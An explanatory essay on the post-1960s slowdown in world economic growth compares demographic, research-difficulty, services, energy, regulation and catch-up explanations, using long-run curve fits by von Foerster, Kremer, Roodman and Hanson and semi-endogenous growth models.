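# Rival explanations for the slowdown of world growth after the 1960s

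## What slowed, when, and what might explain it

World growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century, ending a very long rise in the growth rate of the world economy. The size of that economy is measured by gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries in a year, adjusted for inflation. For most of recorded history, GWP grew faster as it grew larger. Its growth rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. The rate was about 5% in the 1960s, higher than in any decade since, and has been about 3% or less from the 1980s onward. The world economy doubles in 14 years at 5% growth and in 23 years at 3%.

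Researchers disagree about the cause. One candidate is the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as countries grew richer. The five main rival explanations are that ideas have become harder to find, spending shifted towards slow-growing services, energy became more expensive, regulation became heavier, and the period in which poorer countries could grow quickly by copying richer ones ended.

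### Terms

Exponential growth has a fixed rate, and so a fixed doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the thing growing. Suppose the growth rate of output Y is aY^b, where a and b are positive constants. If b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 100 years, then 50, then 25, then 12.5. These times never add up to more than 200 years, however many doublings there are, so output reaches infinity at a finite date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a hyperbolic curve to twelve thousand years of GWP, and that curve reaches infinity in 2047. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break at some point. The puzzle is why it broke when it did.

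After the break, growth may settle at the rate it has reached. Acceleration has then ended, but growth has not decelerated, because the growth rate has not fallen. An explanation for the end of acceleration need not explain a deceleration, or vice versa. Suppose that falling birth rates stopped an economy's growth rate from climbing past 2% a year. That would explain a century of growth at 2%, but not a sudden drop to 1% in one particular decade. An oil crisis could well cause the drop, but it could not explain why the growth rate had been steady rather than rising before the crisis.

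Output per head is output divided by population; for a single country it is gross domestic product (GDP) per person. It is a better guide to living standards than GWP, which can grow merely because there are more people. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, calculate its growth as a remainder:

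growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and labour includes hours worked and the make-up of the workforce. If α is one third and output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of growth, labour for about 0.7, and TFP for the remaining 1.3. TFP reflects better technology, but also anything else that the measured inputs miss, including errors in the data.

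A frontier economy is one that uses the most advanced technology, and economists usually treat the United States as the frontier. A frontier economy can grow only as fast as new technology allows. A poorer country can grow faster for a time by adopting technology the frontier already uses, which is known as catch-up growth. Fernald and colleagues point out that once a country has caught up, it should grow at roughly the same rate as the frontier. A slowdown at the frontier should therefore spread to the countries near it, possibly with a lag.

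The demographic transition is a fall in death rates followed by a fall in birth rates, and Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* describes its stages. At first, births and deaths are both high and population barely grows. Then health improves and deaths fall while births stay high, so population grows fast. Later, parents choose to have fewer children because more of them survive, children contribute less economically, and women gain more power in the family and in society. The gap between births and deaths closes and rapid growth ends. In England and Wales the gap opened after 1750 and began to narrow around the 1870s. In Sweden death rates started to fall around 1800, while birth rates stayed high until the 1860s. Extra output tended to support extra people before the transition, but richer societies no longer had more children after it.

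### Four events with different dates

Discussions of the slowdown often run four events together, though they happened at different times and in different places.

World population growth peaked in the 1960s. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, while Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, which uses newer United Nations estimates from 2024, puts it at 2.3% in 1963. In the World Bank's series, available as *Population Growth for World* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the rate stayed between 2.0% and 2.1% from 1963 to 1971. Growth was so nearly constant in those years that no argument should depend on which one was the peak. The rate then declined slowly, to 1.7% in 1990, and fell below 1% only in 2020. United Nations demographers expect the population to reach about 10.3 billion towards the end of this century and then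 shrink, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

GWP growth fell sooner and more steeply. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022) shows average growth rising from 5.1% a year in the 1950s to 5.5% in the 1960s, then falling to 4.1% in the 1970s, a decade that included a global recession in 1975.

Productivity growth in the rich countries slowed sharply after 1973. In the United States, output per hour grew by 3.19% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.53% from 1974 to 1995, according to Federal Reserve figures. Growth recovered to 3.15% from 1996 to 2003, then fell to 1.39% from 2004 to 2016. Total factor productivity (TFP) followed the same pattern; the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* puts its annual growth at 2.0% in 1960–73, zero in 1973–81, 1.7% in 1997–2005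 and 0.4% in 2005–18.

Labour productivity in Germany, France, Italy and Spain grew more slowly in 1995–2007 than in the fifteen years before, while its growth sped up in the United States and Britain. Fernald and colleagues find that TFP growth in northern Europe picked up after 1995 about as much as in America, but they warn that the older and newer European data do not match well. After 2007 productivity growth was slow in all the large economies they studied. American output per hour grew faster in the most recent figures, rising by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. One year is too short to count as a change of trend.

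Unlike all of these, output per head at the frontier has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson traces this steady rate back some 150 years and sees no sign of acceleration, and perhaps a recent slowdown. Growth in output per head thus stopped accelerating some sixty years or more before world population growth peaked.

The steady 2% and the break of 1973 can both be true of the United States because long averages hide swings. Weighting each period in the Federal Reserve figures by its length gives average growth in output per hour of about 2.1% a year from 1890 to 2016. Growth was exceptionally fast in the quarter-century after 1948. The 1.53% of 1974–95 is not far below the 1.73% of 1890–1918 or the 1.78% of 1930–47. So although growth after 1973 collapsed compared with the 1960s, over the whole record the change looks more like the end of a boom. An explanation of the slowdown therefore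 also has to account for the fast growth before it.

### The record by decade

GWP is population multiplied by output per head, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates. The table below shows both rates. Output per head comes from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, another World Bank series, and population comes from the series already described. The 2010s row stops at 2019 so that the whole pandemic falls in the last row.

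| Period | Population growth (% a year) | Growth of output per head (% a year) | GWP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1970–80 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2000–10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010–19 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2019–24 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, GWP growth fell by 2.1 percentage points. Slower population growth arithmetically accounts for 0.8 of a point, or about two fifths of the fall. The rest, about 1.2 points, came from slower growth of output per head, which needs a further explanation. If the comparison ends in 2019–24 instead, the total fall is 2.6 points and the shares hardly change.

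The timing supports the demographic account less than these shares suggest. Nearly all of the fall in GWP growth had happened by the 1980s, when population growth had come down by only 0.2 of a point. The rest of that fall came from growth in output per head, which dropped from 3.1% to 1.3%. From the 1980s to the 2010s, population growth fell by another 0.6 of a point, but growth in output per head rose by almost as much, so GWP growth stayed at 3%. Slower population growth therefore does far more to explain why GWP growth did not recover after the 1980s than why it fell in the first place. Had population kept growing at its 1960s rate, with output per head as it was, GWP would have grown by 3.9% a year in the 2010s.

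This calculation captures only the direct effect of population. If people are also the source of new ideas, slower population growth will in time hold back output per head, so population could also explain part of the remaining three fifths. This effect would probably build up slowly, as smaller generations reached working age, so it is a poor explanation for a drop within a few years of 1973. World output per head also depends on where people live. When population grows fastest in poor countries, the world average rises more slowly than output per head does in a typical country.

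The size of the slowdown also depends on the prices used to add countries together. The table measures output in constant US dollars. Roodman's figures adjust for purchasing power, which gives more weight to poorer countries, where a dollar buys more. In his series GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7% a year, compared with 3.0% in the table. The fall in growth since the 1960s is probably smaller by that measure, because China and India count for more.

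The last row also needs care. The World Bank (2026) puts world growth at 2.9% in 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027. Including 2025 and the forecast for 2026, growth since 2019 averages about 2.6%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’* that the decade is on course to be the weakest since the 1960s. But it has also had a pandemic, a war in Ukraine, a surge of inflation, a steep rise in interest rates and a conflict in the Middle East that disrupted oil supplies. These shocks explain some of the weakness, and their effects need not last.

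The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) tries to strip out temporary shocks by estimating potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Its estimate for the world falls from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s and 2.2% in the 2020s. TFP growth falls from 1.4% to 1.1% and then 0.8%, which accounts for more than 40% of the decline in potential growth. Slower investment and slower labour force growth also contribute. The figures for the 2020s are largely projections. Even so, the estimates point to a recent slowdown that does not appear in actual growth until after 2019, because the financial crisis depressed actual growth in the 2000s.

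### Six explanations

The demographic explanation starts from a feedback loop: more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. The loop broke once people stopped having more children as they got richer. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating in the frontier economies soon after about 1880, Davidson's date for their demographic transition, and worldwide after population growth peaked in the 1960s.

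If ideas are becoming harder to find, each percentage point of productivity growth takes more researchers than the one before. Once the number of researchers stops rising fast enough to compensate, growth should slow gradually, first at the technological frontier and later elsewhere.

In Baumol's cost disease, industries with slow productivity growth, such as teaching and nursing, tend to become more expensive and take a larger share of spending, which lowers average productivity growth. The drag should build over decades as workers move from factories into services, starting around the middle of the twentieth century in rich countries and later in poorer ones.

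According to the energy explanation, cheap and plentiful fuel drove the post-war boom, and higher fuel prices ended it. If so, the slowdown should have begun abruptly with the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, hit oil importers hardest, and eased when energy became cheap again.

One explanation is that regulation of safety, the environment and construction made it slower and more expensive to bring new plants, buildings and products into use. If so, growth should have weakened from about 1970, when the United States greatly expanded such rules, and weakened most in the countries and industries with the heaviest regulatory burden.

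Finally, Western Europe and Japan grew very fast after the Second World War by adopting American technology, and they had less left to adopt as they caught up. If this explains the slowdown, their growth should have slowed around the 1970s, earliest in the countries that had closed the most of the gap. The United States was already the technological leader, so its growth should not have slowed for this reason.

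These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and some can be combined. Davidson combines the demographic transition with the claim that new ideas are getting harder to find. In this account, growth stopped accelerating when the feedback loop ended, and a growing number of researchers then roughly offset the rising difficulty of research, which kept frontier growth near 2%. Energy, regulation and the end of catch-up are mainly explanations for the deceleration of the 1970s, and all three could be right without explaining why frontier growth had stopped rising by 1900. Which explanations are right matters for AI because systems that did the work of researchers could restore the feedback loop, in which more output funds more AI and more AI finds more ideas. Such systems would have much less effect if energy, regulation or slow-growing services limited growth.

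## Long-run records: when growth stopped accelerating

Several researchers have fitted one curve to centuries of world population or output and then looked for the date at which the record leaves it. Their curves come from the equation for hyperbolic growth given earlier, written here with different letters:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, and researchers estimate the constants s and B from the data. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Doubling y doubles the growth rate if B is 1, raises it by about 41% if B is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if B is 0.

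The earlier example of growth that reaches infinity at a finite date had a B of 1, but any B above 0 has the same result. The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the equation is the same as dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Its solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

where y₀ is the starting size and t is the number of years since the start. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must eventually reach zero, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. The wait is 1/(B × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. An economy growing at 3% a year would reach infinity in 33 years if B were 1, in 61 years if B were 0.55 and in 333 years if B were 0.1. A smaller B postpones the date but never removes it.

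### The population forecast of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an early fit of this kind in *Science* in November 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and arrived at a formula:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

This corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The date hardly depended on the most recent data. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years from the population figures of his time, and Elizabeth I to within 110 years from those of hers.

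They did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and points to its discussion section, where they look forward to some mechanism for keeping numbers under control. When the date arrived last month, the world had about 8.3 billion people, the figure given in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

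The date when the formula failed is less obvious. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compared it with the actual record and found that it held until the 1990s. The table below lists the formula's results alongside the population figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the hyperbolic curve described earlier.

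| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

The supposedly alarmist formula underestimated world population for more than thirty years after publication. It implied annual growth of 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was about 2% in the 1960s and then declined, falling below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. Total population did not fall below the formula's figure until the mid-1990s, because the total includes all the growth of earlier years. The formula's failure could therefore be dated to the 1960s, when growth stopped accelerating, to the mid-1970s or to the mid-1990s.

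Three decades later, the economist Michael Kremer gave the same equation stronger support in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that more people produce more technology and that technology limits how many people can live. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which means a B of 1. Kremer tested this on a series going back a million years, using the population at each date to predict growth up to the next. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimates of B include 1.03 and, for data ending in 1960, 1.22. DeLong (1998) summarises the result as showing that the proportionality held until about 1950.

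Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the proposed mechanism in a way that a curve through world totals cannot, because world totals cover only one history.

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman fitted the equation to output instead of population, though the two are nearly the same for the distant past. To estimate output, Roodman multiplied published population estimates by output per head, taken mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's estimates start in the year 1 and are sparse before 1500, so Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and filled the later gaps by assuming that income rose with population. In the resulting series, gross world product rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000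 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices.

Earlier researchers had treated departures from the curve as errors that did not affect later years. In Roodman's model, shocks accumulate, so a plague or an invention that comes a century early changes the starting point for everything afterwards. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories, and output reaches infinity much sooner in some than in others.

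The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so values between about 0.45 and 0.65 are compatible with the data. The date of 2047 mentioned earlier is a median, meaning that half of the simulated histories starting from actual output in 2019 reach infinity by then. Other samples give a B between 0.43 and 0.63 and median dates between 2041 and 2073. A statistical test firmly rejects constant exponential growth over the whole period. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used a different method and reached a similar date, 2052 give or take ten years. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because researchers in this field draw on many of the same historical estimates.

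Roodman then checked where the curve fails. For each date in the series, the model gives a range of likely values based on the previous observation. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered at random across these ranges. But those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 sit higher and higher in their ranges, and from 1960 onwards each one sits lower than the last. The contrast became sharper when Roodman repeated the test using only the data available before each observation. Given the model, output was surprisingly high in the first century of the industrial revolution and has been surprisingly low since 1960.

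The next table shows the size of the shortfall. The middle column uses Roodman's preferred estimates of s and B, starts each decade from actual GWP, and leaves out the random shocks.

| Period | Growth on the fitted curve (% a year) | Actual GWP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 1960–70 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1970–80 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
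| 2000–10 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 2010–19 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Growth after the war was more than twice as fast as the curve implied, and it did not fall below the curve until the 1980s. That date is approximate because the slow recent decades helped to determine the curve. A curve fitted only to earlier data would probably rise more steeply and show a shortfall sooner. Even so, the fall in growth and its failure to accelerate are separate puzzles. The table shows that growth fell by 1.4 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, but by the 2010s it was 3.8 points below the curve, mostly because the acceleration implied by the curve did not happen.

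Roodman also fitted the model to other series. Population alone gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median date of 2175 instead of 2047, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman presumes that the worldwide fall in fertility explains the delay. The model fits output per head badly, because output per head barely moved for millennia and then rose suddenly. If the fitted curve for world output per head starts in 10,000 BCE, it typically reaches infinity before 6800 BCE. The curve for France, which Roodman used to represent the technological frontier, does so about 150 years later. France is a doubtful stand-in for the modern frontier, because in Roodman's data its output per head grew by 4.4% a year in the 1960s, while it was still catching up with America, and by 0.6% in the 2000s.

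### The inference that population caused the break

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. The doubling time shrank along a nearly straight line for thousands of years, heading for zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander, who credited most of the good ideas in the post to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, drew a causal conclusion from this pattern.

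Alexander attributes the slowdown to a break in the feedback loop between people and ideas. Population left its hyperbolic path at the same time, and extra wealth now bought education and machines, which cannot invent anything, instead of more inventors. Output per head also fell away from its earlier path, which Alexander takes as a sign that fewer people meant fewer ideas.

One reader objected that the graph's horizontal axis showed years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the most recent decades across a large part of the page. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches those points together, close to a straight line. The graph did exaggerate how sudden the break was. Alexander replied with a graph of Christiano's that shows the same break and needs no reference year, because its horizontal axis is the size of the economy. Roodman's data confirm that the break is real.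 Growth peaked at 5% a year in the 1960s, when GWP was between $8 trillion and $14 trillion, and had fallen to about 3% by the time GWP passed $20 trillion.

Alexander treats 1960 as the last year in which the doomsday formula held. In fact it held for more than thirty years longer for the population total, and about fifteen years longer for the growth rate. But 1960 is roughly when population growth stopped accelerating, and that is the date that matters for the argument.

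### Comparing the dates

If falling fertility ended the acceleration, it should have come first, with a delay long enough for smaller generations to grow up.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Fertility starts to fall in the frontier economies | 1880 |
| Output per head at the frontier stops accelerating | 1900 |
| World population growth peaks | 1960s |
| GWP growth peaks | 1960s |
| Population growth falls below the 1960 formula | mid-1970s |
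| GWP growth falls below Roodman's fitted curve | 1980s |
| World population falls below the 1960 formula | mid-1990s |

At the frontier, fertility began to fall before growth stopped accelerating, but only shortly before. Children born in 1880 were only starting work in 1900, and a smaller generation would have affected research later still. Fertility also fell gradually, so this explanation would suggest a later and less sudden end to acceleration than a sharp one by 1900, although that date is too imprecise to rule the explanation out. Acceleration may also have ended earlier than 1900. Roodman finds that American output per head has grown by a steady 1.7% a year on average since 1820, and on that reading the United States had little acceleration for falling fertility to end.

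Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no comparable fall in the growth of output per head. If new ideas depended only on the number of Americans, growth in output per head should have weakened long ago. But ideas also cross borders, and the share of people doing research can rise, so this evidence counts more against a simple version of the population theory than against the theory as a whole.

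World population growth and GWP growth both peaked in the 1960s, but some coincidence is automatic because GWP growth includes population growth. Any effect of slower population growth on ideas would have come too late to explain the slowdown, since people born after 1970 began research careers only in the 1990s. Alexander partly recognises the problem, noting that most new technology comes from a few advanced countries whose populations stabilised earlier than the world's. If so, the flow of ideas should also have stopped accelerating earlier, and something else must explain why the world economy went on accelerating until the 1960s.

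In Roodman's data, world output per head grew by 1.3% a year between 1870 and 1913 and by 3.0% a year in the 1960s, although growth at the frontier was not trending upwards. The most likely reason for the rise is that more countries were adopting existing technology. If so, the 1960s peak reflects at least a peak in population growth and a burst of catching up, and growth at the frontier had stopped accelerating earlier, as a separate event.

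### Whether there was a trend to break

All of these arguments assume that growth had been accelerating smoothly for thousands of years. Ben Garfinkel disputes this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Other datasets, including archaeological ones that economists had not used before, did not clearly show a hyperbolic pattern, and the best-founded ones were slightly at odds with it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks this could just as well have been a single transition from slow to fast growth.

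The ancient evidence for accelerating growth is fragile. In the figures Roodman uses, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. These rates assume that 168 million people were alive in the year 1. If the true number was 50% higher, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within the margin of 75% either way that Roodman takes from a standard historical database.

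Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but thought it removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The data after 1500 are better and show growth speeding up repeatedly. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. However, a single transition spread over four centuries could produce the same sequence, so the post-1500 data alone are not enough to distinguish it from continuous acceleration.

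Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), when the question is whether B exceeds 0, because the curve reaches infinity for any B above 0. This is a fair correction, and an estimate of 0.55 is evidence against Kremer's exact proportionality but not against acceleration. However, the early data do not establish that B is positive, since Garfinkel's regression on population figures up to 1700 gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The evidence for a positive B therefore comes largely from the last few centuries, when a single transition would also look like a trend. Roodman conceded that growth may well have sped up in episodes.

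The economist Robin Hanson had already developed that alternative in detail. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, described two million years of output as a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. One version adds four exponential curves together:

| Phase | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
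| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four exponential phases had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The phases fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola of von Foerster's kind has three. The unnamed phase seems to be there mainly to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

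On this reading, growth is normally steady and accelerates only while one phase is replacing another. Growth would then have stopped accelerating in the twentieth century simply because the transition to industry was complete. But steady growth within a phase does not explain why growth slowed. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, and growth has been well below that since the 1970s.

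The problem is worse for the version Hanson preferred, in which three phases blend gradually. Its industrial phase has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or nearly 12% growth a year, and becomes dominant only around 2020. Growth should therefore have kept rising during the period when it fell. Christiano also made this point against Garfinkel, arguing that the recent stagnation is awkward for a series of exponentials as well as for a hyperbola.

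Both approaches also leave open whether the present slowdown is only a pause. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Sixty years is short compared with those slowdowns, but in a theory where growth depends on size, a pause should be measured by how much the economy expands. By that measure this one is already long, because GWP rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, after rising only about sixfold between 1000 and 1820.

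### Why the curves cannot identify a cause

Curve-fitting can date the break in world growth to within a few decades. Growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was clearly below the long-run trend, if there was one. The method cannot find the break in the leading economies around 1900, because world totals combine them with economies that were still catching up.

The cause is harder to identify because growth in the equation depends on a single variable, y, which stands for everything that expands with the economy: people, machines, schooling, knowledge and the use of natural resources. Roodman shows that when these inputs feed one another, they accelerate together, and a single curve describes each of them well. If any important input stopped responding to output, the whole system could depart from that curve, and the fitted curve would look much the same whichever input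 was responsible.

Comparing population with output gives only limited help in explaining the slowdown. Output estimates for years before 1800 are based mostly on population estimates, so they cannot show whether population drove output or the reverse. The two series diverge after 1950, but fertility, fuel prices, regulation and the scope for catching up all changed within about twenty years, and a series with one observation per decade has only two or three points for separating their effects. The population curve reaches infinity at a later date than the output curve, which shows that population slowed more relative to its own past, but not that its slowdown caused the slowdown in output. Testing that would require a model of how births affect the production of ideas, precise enough to predict the size of the effect and how long it should take.

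## Growth theory: how falling fertility could end acceleration

Births can affect economic growth because ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts computers with a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use a program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person and on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If a fixed share of people do research, a larger population finds more ideas for everyone to use.

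Non-rivalry also produces increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. A firm that doubles its factories, land and workers doubles its output without needing a second design. If it also finds a better design, output more than doubles. The feedback loop between people and ideas depends on this extra gain.

### Growth while population follows income

Two equations describe the loop, written here without constant factors:

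output = A^σ × L^α

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, L is the population, and R is the number of researchers, a fixed share of L. The exponent σ measures how much ideas raise output. λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce if β is 1, and cuts it to one eighth if β is 3.

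Land does not appear in the first equation because its quantity never changes, but it is the reason why α is below 1: when more people work the same land, each produces less. Land's share of production is 1 − α. (In the TFP formula given earlier, α stood for capital's share instead.)

Kremer took from Thomas Malthus the assumption that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology then makes people more numerous but no richer. Income per head is A^σ × L^(α−1), and if that stays at subsistence, L must rise in proportion to A^(σ/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation gives:

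growth rate of A ∝ A^(λσ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is positive, so λσ/(1 − α) must exceed β. In other words, each new idea must do more to increase the number of researchers than to make the next idea harder to find.

An original calculation shows how closely growth in the number of researchers can offset the decline in what each one adds. Let λ and σ both be 1 and let land's share be one third. When the stock of ideas doubles, the land can support eight times as many people at the same income, so there are eight times as many researchers. If β is 3, each researcher adds only one eighth as much to the growth rate, so growth stays constant. The threshold for β is therefore 3, which is roughly the value Jones obtains from modern American data, assuming λ is 1.

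So if ideas had always been as hard to find as they are now, and land's share had been one third, growth would hardly have accelerated at all. Davidson arrives at the same threshold and thinks it plausible that β was below it in past economies. There are two reasons to agree. First, land's share may have been lower. Kremer called one third a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies did work other than farming. In a model that also includes capital, land's share may be nearer a tenth, which raises the threshold to 10. Second, ideas may have been easier to find in the past. Davidson reports a β estimate of 0.5, fitted to ten thousand years of population and income.

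The same equations explain B, which measures how strongly growth depends on size in the hyperbolic curves. While income stays at subsistence, B equals λ − β(1 − α)/σ. The table below gives B for several cases, again as an original calculation with λ and σ equal to 1.

| β | B if land's share is one third | B if land's share is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
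| 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The population growth rate is exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's model, when ideas never get harder to find. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 1.4 if land's share is one third, or 4.5 if it is one tenth. Growth could therefore have accelerated for a long time even if ideas quickly became harder to find, as long as land's share was small enough.

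### When births stop following income

After the demographic transition, more output no longer leads to more people. Suppose that the population now grows at a steady rate n whatever happens to output, and the number of researchers grows with it. The growth rate of ideas then changes as follows:

percentage change in idea growth per year = λn − β × (growth rate of A)

The expanding research workforce pushes idea growth up, while the increasing difficulty of research pulls it down. The faster ideas grow, the stronger the downward pull, so idea growth settles at the rate where the two balance, which is λn/β. Jones's basic model leaves out land and makes output proportional to the number of workers, so output per head grows σ times as fast as ideas:

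long-run growth of output per head = λσn/β

The right-hand side does not depend on the size of the economy, so growth no longer accelerates. With λ and σ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, population growth of 1% a year sustains 0.33% annual growth in output per head, and population growth of 2% sustains 0.67%. American output per head has grown much faster than that, which Jones attributes mainly to increases in schooling and in the share of people doing research.

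Leaving out land overstates the benefit of population growth in a farming economy. Kremer's version includes land, so population growth also causes crowding, which subtracts (1 − α)n from the growth of income per head. The remaining growth is positive only if λσ/(1 − α) exceeds β, the same condition that determined whether growth accelerated before the transition.

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous because people inside the economy produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given. The next table compares its results with those of a theory in which ideas stay equally easy to find.

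| Number of researchers | Ideas stay equally easy to find (β = 0) | Ideas get harder to find (β above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with output | Growth accelerates | Growth accelerates if λσ/(1 − α) exceeds β |
| Grows at a fixed rate | Growth accelerates | Growth settles at a steady rate |
| Stays the same | Growth is steady | Growth fades towards zero |

In this theory, growth stops accelerating because ideas get harder to find and population growth slows. If ideas did not get harder to find, a growing population would make growth accelerate even after the demographic transition, and falling fertility would only slow the acceleration. If ideas did get harder to find but the number of researchers still rose with output, growth could also keep accelerating. Steady growth requires that ideas get harder to find and that the number of researchers no longer rises with output. It makes little sense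 to ask which factor is responsible for the low long-run rate, because halving population growth (n) has the same effect on it as doubling the degree to which ideas get harder to find (β).

Davidson argues that the demographic transition ended the acceleration, because growth accelerates whether β is 0.5 or 3 if population follows output, and is steady at either value if population does not. This is convincing if land's share was a tenth. If it was a third, a rise in β from 0.5 to 3 would have been enough to end the acceleration without any change in fertility. The case for demography as the decisive change therefore depends partly on land's share when fertility began to fall.

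### Smaller families or a biological limit

The link between output and population can break if parents choose to have fewer children as they become richer, or if output grows faster than any population can.

Kremer modelled falling fertility by assuming that population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially as women's pay rises, and education changes what parents want for their children. *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development* (Huang, 2017) presents a full growth model in which parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Faster technological progress makes education more rewarding, so parents eventually have fewer children and invest more in each. Population growth then slows, and the growth of technology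 and income slows after it.

The second mechanism needs no change in what parents want. Women can have only so many children, so there is a maximum rate of population growth. If that rate were 2% a year, land's share were one third and σ were 1, population growth could offset idea growth of up to 0.67% a year, leaving income per head unchanged. Once ideas grew faster than that, income per head would rise. From then on, the number of researchers could grow by at most 2% a year, however fast output rose, so growth would stop accelerating.

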